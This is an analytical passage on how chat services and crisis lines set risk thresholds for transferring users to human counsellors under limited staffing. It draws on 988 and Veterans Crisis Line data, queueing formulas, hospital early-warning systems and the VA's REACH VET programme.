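A crisis line can only answer calls in about nine seconds if a responder is nearly always free. In fiscal 2025, the Veterans Crisis Line answered 99% of about 1.07 million calls, after an average of 8.6 seconds, along with 98% of texts and 89% of chats. It employed 1,149 responders in April 2026. If its conversations were as long as those on 988, each responder would have spent about 330 hours of the year in conversation, roughly a fifth of a full-time job. The true share is probably higher, since veterans' calls may run longer and responders also have notes to write.

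### How fast capacity can change

Officials in all 11 states GAO studied named staff and money as key to answering quickly. Officials in five of those states had trouble recruiting and keeping counsellors, and blamed the stress of the work, uncompetitive pay and the hours. One state described high turnover combined with slow recruitment and training. Under those conditions, a centre can lose capacity in a fortnight and take months to replace it. Even the Veterans Crisis Line, whose staffing was stable overall, lost 18% of its responders in fiscal 2025. Volunteers answer calls to Samaritans in the UK and Ireland, so its capacity depends on how many sign up for each shift, including the unpopular ones in the middle of the night.

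Much of the money for 988 is temporary. SAMHSA awarded states $354.7 million to improve local capacity between September 2023 and September 2026. Officials in one state told GAO that without federal funds they would have to shorten their centre's hours and phase out texts and chats. By March 2026 only about half of the states had set aside their own money. At least 12 have put a surcharge on phone bills, but funding has not kept pace with demand, according to PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026). Wisconsin had still not provided permanent funding in September 2026, as Code (2026) reported in *Despite bipartisan support, 988 Crisis Lifeline faces funding shortage*.

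The closure of the specialised 988 service for LGBTQ youth shows how abruptly capacity can disappear. The service received 69,571 contacts in June 2025. The Trevor Project, a charity that helped run it, told ABC News that federal funding had let it and other organisations "double our capacity to serve youth", Good Morning America reported. The service closed on 17 July 2025. SAMHSA said it had spent all the service's funding, while NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026) describes an abrupt shutdown by the Trump administration. Young people could still contact the general line but could no longer choose a counsellor trained to support LGBTQ youth.

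Congress later provided $33.1 million, enough to pay about $40 a contact for a year at the June 2025 volume. The option returned on 30 September 2026, after more than a year, according to Witting (2026) in *Lines for Life Welcomes the Return of LGBTQIA+ 988 Option 3*. It returned without the Trevor Project, which had piloted it, as Wise (2026) noted in *LGBTQ+ Youth Crisis Line Is Coming Back Without Trevor Project*. In early December, about two months after the return, KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) described a quick rebound in use. A chatbot company that refers people to an outside line needs to check regularly that the line is still open and answering, because a change in someone else's budget can suddenly make the company's threshold wrong.

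### How much demand chatbots could add

Ajmani and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2025 figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with the company's estimate of 800 million weekly users. Together, these give about 1.2 million people a week. That is more than eight times the 988 Lifeline's average of about 142,000 contacts a week in the year to September 2025.

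The ChatGPT figure counts people worldwide, while the 988 figure counts contacts in the United States, and a few callers ring hundreds of times a week. Not all of the ChatGPT users are in an emergency, and many may not want to talk to a counsellor. People who answered a survey by Ajmani and colleagues said they had turned to a chatbot specifically to avoid stigma or burdening another person.

Still, a small share of 1.2 million could matter. Suppose that a tenth of these users are American, and that a chatbot persuades a tenth of those to contact 988. The line would receive 12,000 more contacts a week, an increase of about 8%. If the chatbot persuaded half of the American users, the increase would be 42%. Both shares are guesses, and the true ones are hard to find because SAMHSA's published statistics cover volume, answer rates, waits and conversation lengths, but not what led callers to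 the line. There is certainly unmet need. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use the line.

A surge of texts and chats to 988 in June and July 2024 gives some idea of what a sudden rise in referrals would do. Outside advertising campaigns and technical improvements caused the surge, and SAMHSA officials told GAO that it contributed to lower answer rates and longer waits. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the average wait for a text was as short as 44 seconds in one month and over 12 minutes in another, and the answer rate for chats fell as low as 70%. A chatbot company that made its helpline banner more persuasive could cause a similar surge without anyone at the crisis line knowing why.

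Before a chatbot company lowers its threshold, it could give the helpline an estimate of how many more calls to expect. The administrator of 988 did something similar before the line began directing calls by the caller's location instead of their area code. It estimated how volume would change in each state and met officials from the states that expected the largest increases. A chatbot company knows how many more users would see the helpline number, but it would need a trial to learn how many of them call.

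### From paid hours to a number of escalations

A service with its own responders can calculate its capacity directly:

capacity = (staff hours × usable share) / handling time.

Staff hours are the hours the service pays for. The usable share is the fraction of those hours that responders can spend on cases, and handling time is the time a responder spends on one case, including writing notes afterwards.

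In the invented service, 30 counsellors each work an eight-hour shift every day, for a total of 240 paid hours. Breaks, training and meetings with supervisors take up a fifth of that time, leaving 192 available hours, or eight counsellors on duty at any moment. Each transfer takes 30 minutes, including notes, so they could handle 384 transfers a day if each of the eight started a new case as soon as the last one ended.

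The service plans for 200 transfers a day because it wants people to reach a counsellor within about half a minute on average. Those cases take up 100 of the 192 available hours, so utilisation is 52% and the usable share of paid hours is 80% × 52%, or about 42%. A service that ignored utilisation would set its threshold for almost twice as many cases as its counsellors could answer promptly.

Estimates of handling time need as much care as estimates of staff hours. If conversations lengthened from 30 minutes to 35, the same 100 hours would cover 171 transfers instead of 200. SAMHSA officials said longer conversations and more texts contributed to lower answer rates for texts and chats in the summer of 2025. At average 988 lengths, the 100 hours would cover about 430 phone calls but only 113 text conversations.

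Handling time can also depend on the threshold. If a counsellor needs 45 minutes for an emergency and 20 for a false alarm, cases in band A, half of which are emergencies, take 32.5 minutes on average. Adding band B lowers the average to about 26 minutes, because only a quarter of the combined cases are emergencies. A service that measures handling time under a strict threshold may therefore underestimate how many cases it could take under a looser one, so it should measure again after each change to the threshold. The same calculation works for staff who read alerts before anyone contacts the user, as OpenAI's reviewers do, using reading time instead of conversation time.

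### Why responders need idle time

Keeping counsellors idle for nearly half of their available time looks wasteful, and a manager under pressure to cut costs will notice it. The reason for it is easiest to see with a single counsellor. Let *u* be her utilisation, and measure time in units of one handling time. If the average wait is *W*, each person spends *W* + 1 units with the service, first waiting and then talking. People arrive at a rate of *u* per unit, so on average *u* × (*W* + 1) of them are waiting or talking. A newcomer has to wait for all of these people, at an average of one unit each. Hence

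*W* = *u* × (*W* + 1), which gives *W* = *u* / (1 − *u*).

At 80% utilisation the average wait is four handling times, or two hours if conversations last 30 minutes. At 90% it is nine handling times (four and a half hours), and at 95% it is 19 (nine and a half hours). At 100% the formula divides by zero, and in practice the queue tends to keep growing. The counsellor cannot save idle time for an evening when three people arrive at once, so she needs slack in her schedule to catch up.

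This is the simplest model of a queue. It assumes that people arrive at random and independently of one another, that they wait their turn and never give up, and that conversations vary so much in length that one that has already lasted a while is no closer to ending than one that has just begun. Real conversations vary less. If they all took the same time, the average wait would be half as long, but it would still grow without limit as utilisation approached 100%.

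Sharing a queue helps far more. If the eight counsellors in the invented service each had a separate queue, at 52% utilisation the average wait would be 33 minutes. With one queue for all eight, it is 34 seconds, because a caller waits only when all of them are busy at once. The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out the formula for this case, now called Erlang C, for telephone exchanges in 1917. Let *c* be the number of counsellors and *a* the average number who would be busy if nobody had to wait, which here is 100 hours of work divided by 24, or about 4.2. The chance that a newcomer has to wait is

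*P* = *T* / (*S* + *T*), where *T* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*) and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

and the average wait, in handling times, is *P* / (*c* − *a*). The table applies the formula to eight counsellors and 30-minute transfers.

| Transfers a day | Utilisation | Share of people who have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52% | 7% | 34 seconds |
| 250 | 65% | 20% | 2 minutes |
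| 300 | 78% | 42% | 7 minutes |
| 350 | 91% | 73% | 31 minutes |
| 384 | 100% | everyone, eventually | grows without limit |

The first 50 extra transfers a day add about a minute and a half to the average wait, but going from 300 to 350 adds 24 minutes. A manager who raises the load gradually and sees little harm at each step could therefore go too far. Even in the first row, where the average wait is 34 seconds, most people don't wait at all but 7%, about 14 people a day, wait nearly eight minutes each. Some of them will be in an emergency. The service should therefore set a target for the longest waits as well as the average, as the Veterans Crisis Line does with its goal of answering 95% of calls within 20 seconds. Between cases, counsellors can do work that they can drop at once, such as reading a sample of old conversations.

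Larger pools can run at higher utilisation. Twenty counsellors could keep the average wait to about two minutes at 80% utilisation, but eight could do so only at about 65%. The national backup centres give 988 some of this advantage, since calls that a busy local centre cannot answer go to a much larger pool. But backup counsellors know less about local clinics and mobile crisis teams, and officials told GAO that they chose the two-minute limit to keep waits short while still giving callers a chance of a local answer. The backup centres work only in English, so Spanish speakers do not have this protection. In September 2025 the Spanish service answered about 84% of its calls, compared with 90% for the line as a whole. A chat service that divides its counsellors by language or speciality should calculate each group's capacity separately, because each small group will need a larger share of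 idle time than the whole team would.

Erlang C overstates waits because it assumes that nobody hangs up. A later model, Erlang A (for "abandonment"), limits how long each caller will wait. Suppose that the invented service takes 300 transfers a day and that people are willing to wait ten minutes on average. The average wait then falls from seven minutes to 53 seconds because about 9% of people, or 26 a day, leave before a counsellor answers, which shortens the queue for everyone else. Anyone who looked only at waiting times would think the service was coping well. For a shop's helpline, the difference between the two models mostly affects staffing costs, but in a crisis service the 26 people who left may include some whose emergencies the system had correctly identified. The service should count anyone who leaves the queue after an escalation as not yet helped.

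### Average capacity and the worst hour

Transfers arrive faster at some times of day than others, but all of these figures assume a constant average rate. The centre that answers 988 calls in Utah receives about 400 a day, with spikes around 9 a.m. and from about 4 p.m. to 2 a.m., according to KSL's *Utah 988 lifeline sees summer increase in calls*. Calls also increase in summer, when staff find they last slightly longer. In Kansas, monthly volume in 2025 ranged from 2,487 in February to 3,796 in October, according to Kansas Press Association's *Kansas council urges Legislature to increase funding to state’s 988 suicide lifeline* (2026). A centre with just enough staff for February would have faced about 50% more work in October.

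Suppose that 125 of the invented service's 200 daily transfers arrive in the ten hours from 4 p.m. to 2 a.m. That is 12.5 an hour, the same rate as 300 a day. With eight counsellors on duty, the average wait in those hours is about seven minutes, even though the daily total is what the service planned for. The service can fix this by moving shifts so that eleven counsellors work in those hours and six at other times. This would keep the average wait to about half a minute or less at all hours, and would take 194 available hours a day instead of 192.

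A service needs a forecast to move shifts in advance. The administrator of 988 gives centres a planning tool that compares the staffing they report every two weeks with a call forecast that it generally updates daily. One state told GAO that it uses the tool to put more people on duty when it expects more calls. A chat company has the advantage that it can see conversations building up on its own service before any of them reaches a counsellor.

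If the counsellors cannot change their hours, the service has to work out its capacity hour by hour. Eight people can take about 8.3 transfers an hour while keeping the average wait near half a minute, so about 42 of the evening's 125 transfers are more than they can handle at that wait. A single threshold for the whole day would have to be strict enough for the evening, which would leave counsellors idle in the early afternoon while people just below the threshold got no help. The service could instead adjust the threshold as the queue grows or shrinks.

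## Setting the threshold for a fixed number of responders

At its cost threshold of 2%, the invented service would transfer 780 people a day, but its counsellors can take only 200. The service therefore has to leave 580 people with the software, even though it expects transferring them would do more good than harm on average.

### Ranking cases by expected benefit

The service ranks conversations by the expected net benefit of a transfer and transfers them in order, starting with the highest, until the places run out or it reaches the cost threshold, whichever comes first. The expected net benefit is again *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, with *B* at 50 and *C* at 1, so one unit is the harm of one false alarm.

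| Band | Risk score | Net benefit of one transfer | Conversations a day | Places needed to get this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 24.5 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 0.15 | 6.65 | 200 | 280 |
| C | 0.04 | 1.04 | 500 | 780 |
| D | about 0.0001 | −0.99 | 99,220 | 100,000 |

The 200 places are filled by all of band A and 120 of the 200 conversations in band B. Counsellors reach 40 + 18 = 58 emergencies a day and handle 142 false alarms. No other use of the places gives a better result on average, because any change would replace someone on the list with someone who has a lower expected benefit. For instance, replacing one band B conversation with one from band C would lose 5.61 units.

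The service still has to choose 120 of the 200 people with the same score. Choosing at random is fairer than taking the first 120 to arrive, which would shut out people who need help late in the day. Real scores seldom tie like this. If the scores in band B were spread evenly from 10% to 20%, the top 120 would be those above 14%, and they would include about 20 emergencies instead of 18. The capacity threshold, the lowest threshold whose escalations the responders can handle, would then be 14%. The service should use the higher of its two thresholds, here 14% rather than 2%.

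Sorting by risk score gives the same order as sorting by benefit only if a transfer helps every person in an emergency equally. Suppose one user with a score of 0.15 is already talking to a therapist, so a transfer would avert 10 units of harm instead of 50. The expected net benefit is then 0.65, which puts this user below everyone in band C. *Targeting resources efficiently and justifiably by combining causal machine learning and theory* proposes estimating the effect of a resource on each person or group, and argues that this lets organisations get more benefit from the same resources. A service with too little data to estimate this can at least move people down the list when it knows they already have help.

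### What one more place is worth

A 201st place would go to another conversation in band B, with a net benefit of 0.15 × 50 − 0.85 = 6.65 units. This is the shadow price of a place, and it equals the net benefit of the last case that fits, because that case would lose its counsellor if somebody else took up the time.

The shadow price also gives the threshold directly. If each transfer uses time worth 6.65 units to another person, it does more good than harm only when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* exceeds 6.65. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

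*p* > (*C* + 6.65) / (*B* + *C*) = 7.65 / 51 = 15%.

With a shadow price of zero, the same formula gives the cost threshold of 2%. This shadow price is an average for the day, but the actual value changes from minute to minute with the queue.

| Places a day | Emergencies reached | Band of the next case | Value of one more place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | A | 24.5 |
| 200 | 58 | B | 6.65 |
| 400 | 75 | C | 1.04 |
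| 800 | 90 | none worth transferring | 0 |

A manager can use these figures to argue for more staff. The 30 counsellors who work each day take 200 transfers, or about 6.7 each. Each of the first 12 extra counsellors would take about 6.7 more cases from band B and so reach about one more emergency a day. After that, every case in band B would be transferred, and it would take nearly four extra counsellors to reach one more emergency a day, because only 4% of the cases in band C are emergencies. These figures don't show whether either increase is worth the salaries, since someone still has to decide how much a unit of harm is worth in money.

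In the last row of the table, with 800 places, the counsellors would have 20 left over after taking bands A to C. Filling those 20 places each day with conversations from band D would find one emergency in about 500 days and cause nearly 10,000 false alarms in that time, each of which would harm the person who received it. The counsellors could instead spend the time on longer conversations or on calling people back the next day.

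### Cases that take longer

So far each transfer has taken 30 minutes. When cases differ in length, the service should rank them by benefit per responder minute, because responder time is limited.

On the 988 Lifeline, calls last 14 minutes on average and text conversations 53. A texter with a score of 0.30 has an expected net benefit of 14.3 units, more than twice the 6.65 of a caller with a score of 0.15. But a counsellor could speak to almost four such callers in the time one text conversation takes, for a total of about 25 units. The expected net benefit per minute is 0.48 units for the calls and 0.27 for the text conversation.

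Longer conversations in the riskier bands can also narrow the gaps between bands without changing their order. For example, if emergencies take 45 minutes and false alarms take 20, band A yields 0.75 units a minute, band B 0.28 and band C 0.05.

Ranking by benefit per minute moves people down the list for needing more time, including those who text because they are deaf or would be overheard at home, and those who need an interpreter. A service may decide to set aside places for them and accept a lower total benefit. It should also use the average length of each kind of contact instead of guessing how long each person will talk, which could easily penalise people who find it hard to explain themselves.

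### Net benefit when places run out

Singh and colleagues use the term "realized net benefit" for the part of a policy's net benefit that an organisation can obtain with its limited resources. The table shows the realized net benefit for the invented service with 200 places, on the assumption that people who do not get a counsellor neither gain nor lose.

| Policy | Emergencies reached | False alarms handled | Usual net benefit per 100,000 | Realised net benefit per 100,000 |
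|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band A only | 40 | 40 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Bands A and B, in order of arrival | 50 | 150 | 65.8 | 47.0 |
| Bands A to C, in order of arrival | 23 | 177 | 76.2 | 19.5 |
| Highest scores first | 58 | 142 | 76.2 if all 780 had places | 55.2 |

Escalating bands A to C is the worst policy once the counsellors' places run out, unless the counsellors take the highest-scoring cases first. An analyst who compared policies without accounting for staff limits would wrongly choose it, because it does best on the usual measure.

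Some services can exceed their usual capacity when the risk is high enough. Singh and colleagues also consider a hospital that can convert surgical beds to intensive care beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit but raises the penalty for a false positive. Similarly, the chat service might have supervisors who can leave other work to take a transfer. If interrupting a supervisor counts as a loss of 5 units, the transfer needs a net benefit above 5, which requires a score above 6/51, or about 12%. The remaining 80 people in band B would then qualify for a supervisor, but nobody in band C would.

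*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of limited staff on a model that Stanford Hospital planned to use. The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 12 months. A high score prompts doctors to offer advance care planning, a conversation about what care the patient would want if seriously ill. An experienced palliative-care nurse read patients' charts and judged 29% of the patients suitable, or about 2.7 of the 9.4 admitted on an average day. The researchers then simulated 5,000 days with different numbers of staff.

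The researchers measured benefit by health spending. Planning saved $8,472 for a suitable patient and cost $3,324 for an unsuitable one, so the cost formula gives a threshold of about 28%. They acknowledge that spending is a poor stand-in for the real aim, care that matches patients' wishes, and report the results as shares of the best-case benefit instead of in dollars. With time for one conversation a day, the hospital got just under half of that benefit. Each additional daily conversation added less, and at five a day there was almost nothing left to gain, because few days had four or more suitable patients.

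The loss would probably be greater in a real hospital. Jung and colleagues capped only the number of correctly flagged patients, so false alarms didn't count toward the limit in their simulation. In practice, doctors with time for one conversation would sometimes spend it on a patient flagged by mistake.

The most useful finding is that, at every starting level of staffing, an outpatient service that reached half of the patients the ward had missed added more benefit than one extra inpatient place a day. Many patients went home before staff could finish the conversation. With three inpatient places a day, an average of two days to complete the planning and one patient in ten declining, the hospital got about two-thirds of the best-case benefit. The outpatient service raised this to 76%.

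The chat service could try the same thing with a call the next day. If other staff make the calls and each call averts half as much harm as a live transfer, the net benefit per call is 0.15 × 25 − 0.85 = 2.9 units for the 80 people in band B who miss out on a transfer. Together, those calls are worth as much as 35 extra live places. For band C, the net benefit per call is only 0.04 units, so those calls would hardly be worth making. The results depend on how many people in danger can safely wait a day, which a service would have to find out before relying on this estimate.

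### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

Hospitals have used thresholds of this kind for longer than chat services have. One of the best-documented examples is the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider and insurer. The system estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and it sends an alert when that risk reaches 8%.

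Workload helped determine the 8% threshold. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot in two of the company's Californian hospitals. A working group on "workload and threshold" weighed the sensitivity of the alerts against the work they would create for clinicians, and the checklist for going live included deciding how many alerts a day staff could accept. At 8%, clinicians had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each true case, which they considered acceptable. The system caught 25% of deteriorations, so the hospitals kept all their usual ways of calling for help.

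For two weeks before the launch, programmers phoned selected doctors about alerts that nobody else could see. This let the hospitals see what sort of patients crossed the threshold before ward staff had to respond to alerts. A chat service could similarly run its classifier without transferring any chats and count how many transfers each threshold would have produced.

Kaiser Permanente then extended the system to its 19 other hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2019. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, report that the 8% threshold produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations. The pilot calculated scores every six hours and the later system every hour, which may explain part of the improvement. At that alert rate, a hospital with 210 patients on these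 wards could expect about six new alerts a day.

Those alerts go to specially trained nurses working elsewhere, not to ward staff. The nurses read the patient's record and, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020), decide whether anyone needs to visit the bedside. If so, they contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The 8% threshold therefore determines how many alerts the remote nurses review, and their judgement determines how many of those lead to a bedside visit. Kaiser Permanente can spread the cost of the remote team over 21 hospitals, but Escobar and colleagues warn that the arrangement may not be feasible for many others.

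The hospitals also had rapid-response nurses on duty at all hours, with no regular patients to leave when an alert came. In the pilot, alerts came third in priority, after cardiac arrests and ordinary calls for the team, because a 12-hour warning leaves some time to respond.

The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert but the system was not yet running. In the first group, 15.8% died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 16% lower in the first group (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimated the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or roughly one death avoided for every 26 stays with an alert.

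The researchers also looked for the harm that a shadow price represents, since attention to patients with alerts could take care away from everyone else. In the 504,889 stays in which the patient never reached the threshold, mortality did not rise (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02), although patients went home very slightly later. This is what one would expect if the response teams had enough slack. Few evaluations of alerts include such a check, and without it a hospital cannot tell whether alerts reduced deaths overall or only shifted them to patients without alerts.

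Kaiser Permanente did not randomise patients, and practical considerations determined the order in which most hospitals joined. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatments or measurements that might explain the fall in deaths, but they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. Randomised evidence on alerts is mixed. An earlier and much smaller trial by Kollef and colleagues found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. In a larger trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, investigators randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use or not use a warning system that draws on nurses' notes. Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it.

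### What the next alert adds

These results are averages over all patients above a threshold. To decide whether to move the threshold, a hospital needs to know what happens to patients who barely reach it, which the averages may not show.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) estimated the effect of alerts on patients near the threshold in four general medicine units in one hospital. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, except that only those above it set off an alert and a joint response by nurses and doctors, so any sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. Among the 963 patients in its main analysis, the study found that the alert reduced the chance of a rapid-response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

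If that figure is right, patients who barely qualified for an alert benefited a great deal. Patients just below the threshold would probably have benefited too, so the hospital had reason to lower the threshold if the staff could manage the extra alerts. But the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the alert might hardly matter or might help a fifth of the patients. The outcome also includes calls to the rapid-response team, which a nurse and doctor already at the bedside may have less need to make.

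The extra work created by a wider alarm rule is easier to measure than the extra benefit. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score* compares two rules for a 24-bed ward of older patients. Under the first, staff respond when a patient's total score reaches 5, and the second adds an alarm whenever any single vital sign scores 3. Over ten days, the wider rule would catch one more real deterioration and produce about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. The paper concludes that the narrower rule is the better balance. That choice is hard to defend if harm to patients is the only consideration, since catching a serious deterioration is surely worth more than 13 unnecessary bedside checks. It makes sense if the nurses are so busy that each check takes them away from something important, so a ward with more nurses might reasonably choose the wider rule.

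A better model can relieve the shortage of responders without any hiring. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) tested a new model on past records from a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The unit's existing rules flagged 38% of critical events in advance and produced 0.10 alerts per patient-day (one patient in the unit for one day). The new model flagged the same share with 0.03 alerts per patient-day.

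With all of the unit's roughly 100 beds full, the old rules would produce ten alerts a day and the new model three. Staff could keep the lighter workload, or lower the threshold until the model also produced ten alerts a day, and miss fewer children than before for the same work. Catching 80% of events would take 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or 20 a day in a full unit that had about two such events every three days. Mehta and colleagues point out that researchers often count alerts once per patient, which understates the work because one child can trigger alerts on many days. Their own figures come from past data, so they show how many alerts staff would have received but not whether any child would have done better.

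### REACH VET and the top 0.1%

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) fixes the number of people it flags rather than the level of risk that triggers a flag. Every month, its REACH VET programme scores the suicide risk of everyone who has recently used VA health care and gives each medical facility the names of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores. A clinician then reviews each patient's care and contacts them to discuss what more might help.

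The 0.1% figure comes from research on how concentrated suicide risk is. According to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), VA researchers looked at the top 0.1% and top 5% of patients to see whether prevention aimed at a small group was feasible. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues note in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021) that patients in the top 0.1% died by suicide at 30 times the rate of VA patients overall.

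Staff can also handle the smaller group. In 2021 it included about 6,800 people a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. At the seven facilities GAO studied, the monthly lists had 16 to 46 names. A 5% cut-off would have made them 50 times as long, with 800 to 2,300 names per facility. Even the short lists were too much at first. In March 2017 staff tried to contact only 43% of the people on them, but this rose to 86% by December 2018 and 99% by June 2022.

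Such a strict cut-off misses nearly everyone who goes on to die by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction model* found that 98.1% of suicides among VA patients were outside the flagged group, and that only 0.05% of flags were followed by a suicide. Preventing every suicide in the flagged group would therefore have reduced the total by about 2%. In its national strategy, the VA acknowledges that targeting people by risk can help relatively small numbers but cannot significantly reduce the overall suicide rate.

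People just below the cut-off are also at risk. McCarthy and colleagues compared patients in the top 0.1% with those between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1%. During the programme, 0.28% of the first group and 0.16% of the second died by suicide within six months. The second group had more than half the risk of the first but received no outreach from the programme.

The same team estimated the programme's effect by comparing changes in the two tiers with changes in equivalent tiers from before the programme began. They associated the programme with a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt, more new safety plans, and fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. They found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found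 no association with suicide or deaths from all causes. Suicide is so rare, even in this group, that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. Their results therefore do not rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The VA may also be wrong to rank people by risk instead of by how much outreach would help them. GAO found that 72% of the names on the monthly lists were repeats, and that more than 1,400 veterans appeared over 20 times. Officials at all seven facilities said that most of the people flagged were already receiving care. These patients may be at the highest risk and still gain less from another phone call than someone who has stopped coming to appointments. VA officials had reached a similar view and proposed a pilot focused on high-risk patients who were losing contact with their treatment. Only about 1,900 names a month are new, and staff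 do not have to repeat the outreach each month, so the same teams might be able to cover a wider tier.

Bias in the scores matters more when the number of places is fixed. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) describes a 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, that revealed how heavily the model weighted being a white man and led to criticism that it was biased against women. Because the programme flags only the top 0.1%, each man whom the model wrongly puts on the list takes someone else's place, whereas without a limit, overstating men's risk would lead to some unnecessary calls to men. The VA has since developed a new version, which *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes as using 650 predictors and data from more than seven million veterans. The programme was still flagging the top 0.1% in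 late 2025, when Congress was pressing the VA to use such models more.

Because each facility ranks only its own patients, the score needed to get on the list differs between facilities. A veteran could qualify at one hospital but not at another with sicker patients. A single national list would reach more people at high risk, but some facilities would receive more names than their staff could call while others would receive hardly any. Local lists are a reasonable compromise as long as staff cannot make calls for other facilities.

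### Whether a capacity threshold hides a shortage

The invented service's 15% threshold is a consequence of employing 30 counsellors, but it looks like a medical finding. A critic could fairly object that it disguises a staffing shortage as a clinical standard. Staff who see the number every day may come to think of people below it as low-risk. If the service loses a third of its counsellors, it can raise the threshold and keep waiting times the same. The shortage would be harder to notice than one on a crisis line, where calls go unanswered, because the people who lose out never join a queue and most never learn that they could have spoken to a counsellor.

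The objection is right about the danger, but ignoring capacity would not help, since escalating all 780 cases in order of arrival would reach fewer than half as many emergencies. A better remedy is to publish both thresholds and the number of people who fall between them. The invented service would report that it would transfer people at 2% based on its weighing of harms, but has only enough staff to transfer them at 15%. It would also report that 580 people a day fall between the two thresholds, that about 32 of them are in an emergency, and that closing the gap would take up to 87 more counsellors. Readers could then see that the 15% threshold comes from the budget.

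Dummett and colleagues report that after the pilot, Kaiser Permanente's business case for bringing the alerts to its other 19 hospitals included a formal request for money to staff every response team properly.

Publishing both numbers works only if the cost threshold is set honestly. A manager could close the gap on paper by deciding that a missed emergency is 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 50 times, which would raise the cost threshold to 15%. People who do not pay for the responders should therefore set that ratio, before they know how many responders there will be. Companies also have a reason not to publish the gap, since doing so would admit that they knowingly leave people in danger without a counsellor, and a lawyer could use it against them. A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring every service to report the same figures.

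## Changing the threshold as the queue grows

With its threshold fixed at 15%, the invented service keeps people waiting about seven minutes on average during the ten busy hours from 4 p.m. In the other 14 hours, it sends the counsellors only about five people an hour. More than five of the eight counsellors are idle at any moment in those hours, while people in bands B and C still talk to software.

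No single threshold suits both periods, so the service should raise it when the queue is long and lower it when counsellors are free.

### The price of a place in the queue

Researchers model the problem in roughly the same way. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score. A team of fixed size handles them at a limited rate, and every minute a case waits adds a penalty. When a new case arrives, the system either leaves it with the software, which risks an error, or adds it to the team's queue.

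*From Waitlists to Well Being* (2026), which models queues for mental health treatment, notes that delays often worsen symptoms and make people more likely to drop out. Those waits last weeks or months, but someone in crisis may give up on a chat queue within minutes.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for deciding whether a language model should answer a question itself or defer it to human experts. The system should defer when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of adding the question to the queue. The marginal cost is the cost of the expert's time plus the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue one case longer.

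The second part includes delays to people who have not arrived yet. *Learning-Based Optimal Admission Control in a Single-Server Queuing System* cites a 1969 result by Naor about customers who decide for themselves whether to join a queue. The queue length at which they should stop joining, for the good of everyone, is never greater than the length at which they would stop out of self-interest, because each customer considers their own wait but not the delay to people behind them. A chat service would make the same mistake if it transferred everyone who would still benefit after waiting their turn.

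The main experiments by Saketos and colleagues show how quickly the threshold for deferring can rise as the queue grows. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. In the final round, when there are no later questions to delay, these figures imply that the system should defer if the chance of error is above 31% with an empty queue, 56% with three questions waiting, and 91% with seven. Earlier in the run, the delay to later questions raises the threshold further. The paper states its thresholds in terms of the model's accuracy rather than its risk of error, so they fall as the queue grows.

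### Thresholds for the invented service

Under the same rule, the chat service transfers a chat only when the expected net benefit, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, exceeds *P*, the current shadow price of a place in the queue. The threshold for *p* is therefore (*C* + *P*) / (*B* + *C*). This is the same formula as with a static shadow price, except that *P* now changes whenever someone joins or leaves the queue.

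Suppose that the queue has room for eight people and that each person in it loses 0.3 units a minute, or 18 an hour. In the evening, about 5 people an hour arrive in band A, 12.5 in band B and 31 in band C. At other times the figures are about 2, 5 and 13. Let *n* be the number of people waiting for or talking to a counsellor. The prices have to satisfy one equation for each value of *n*:

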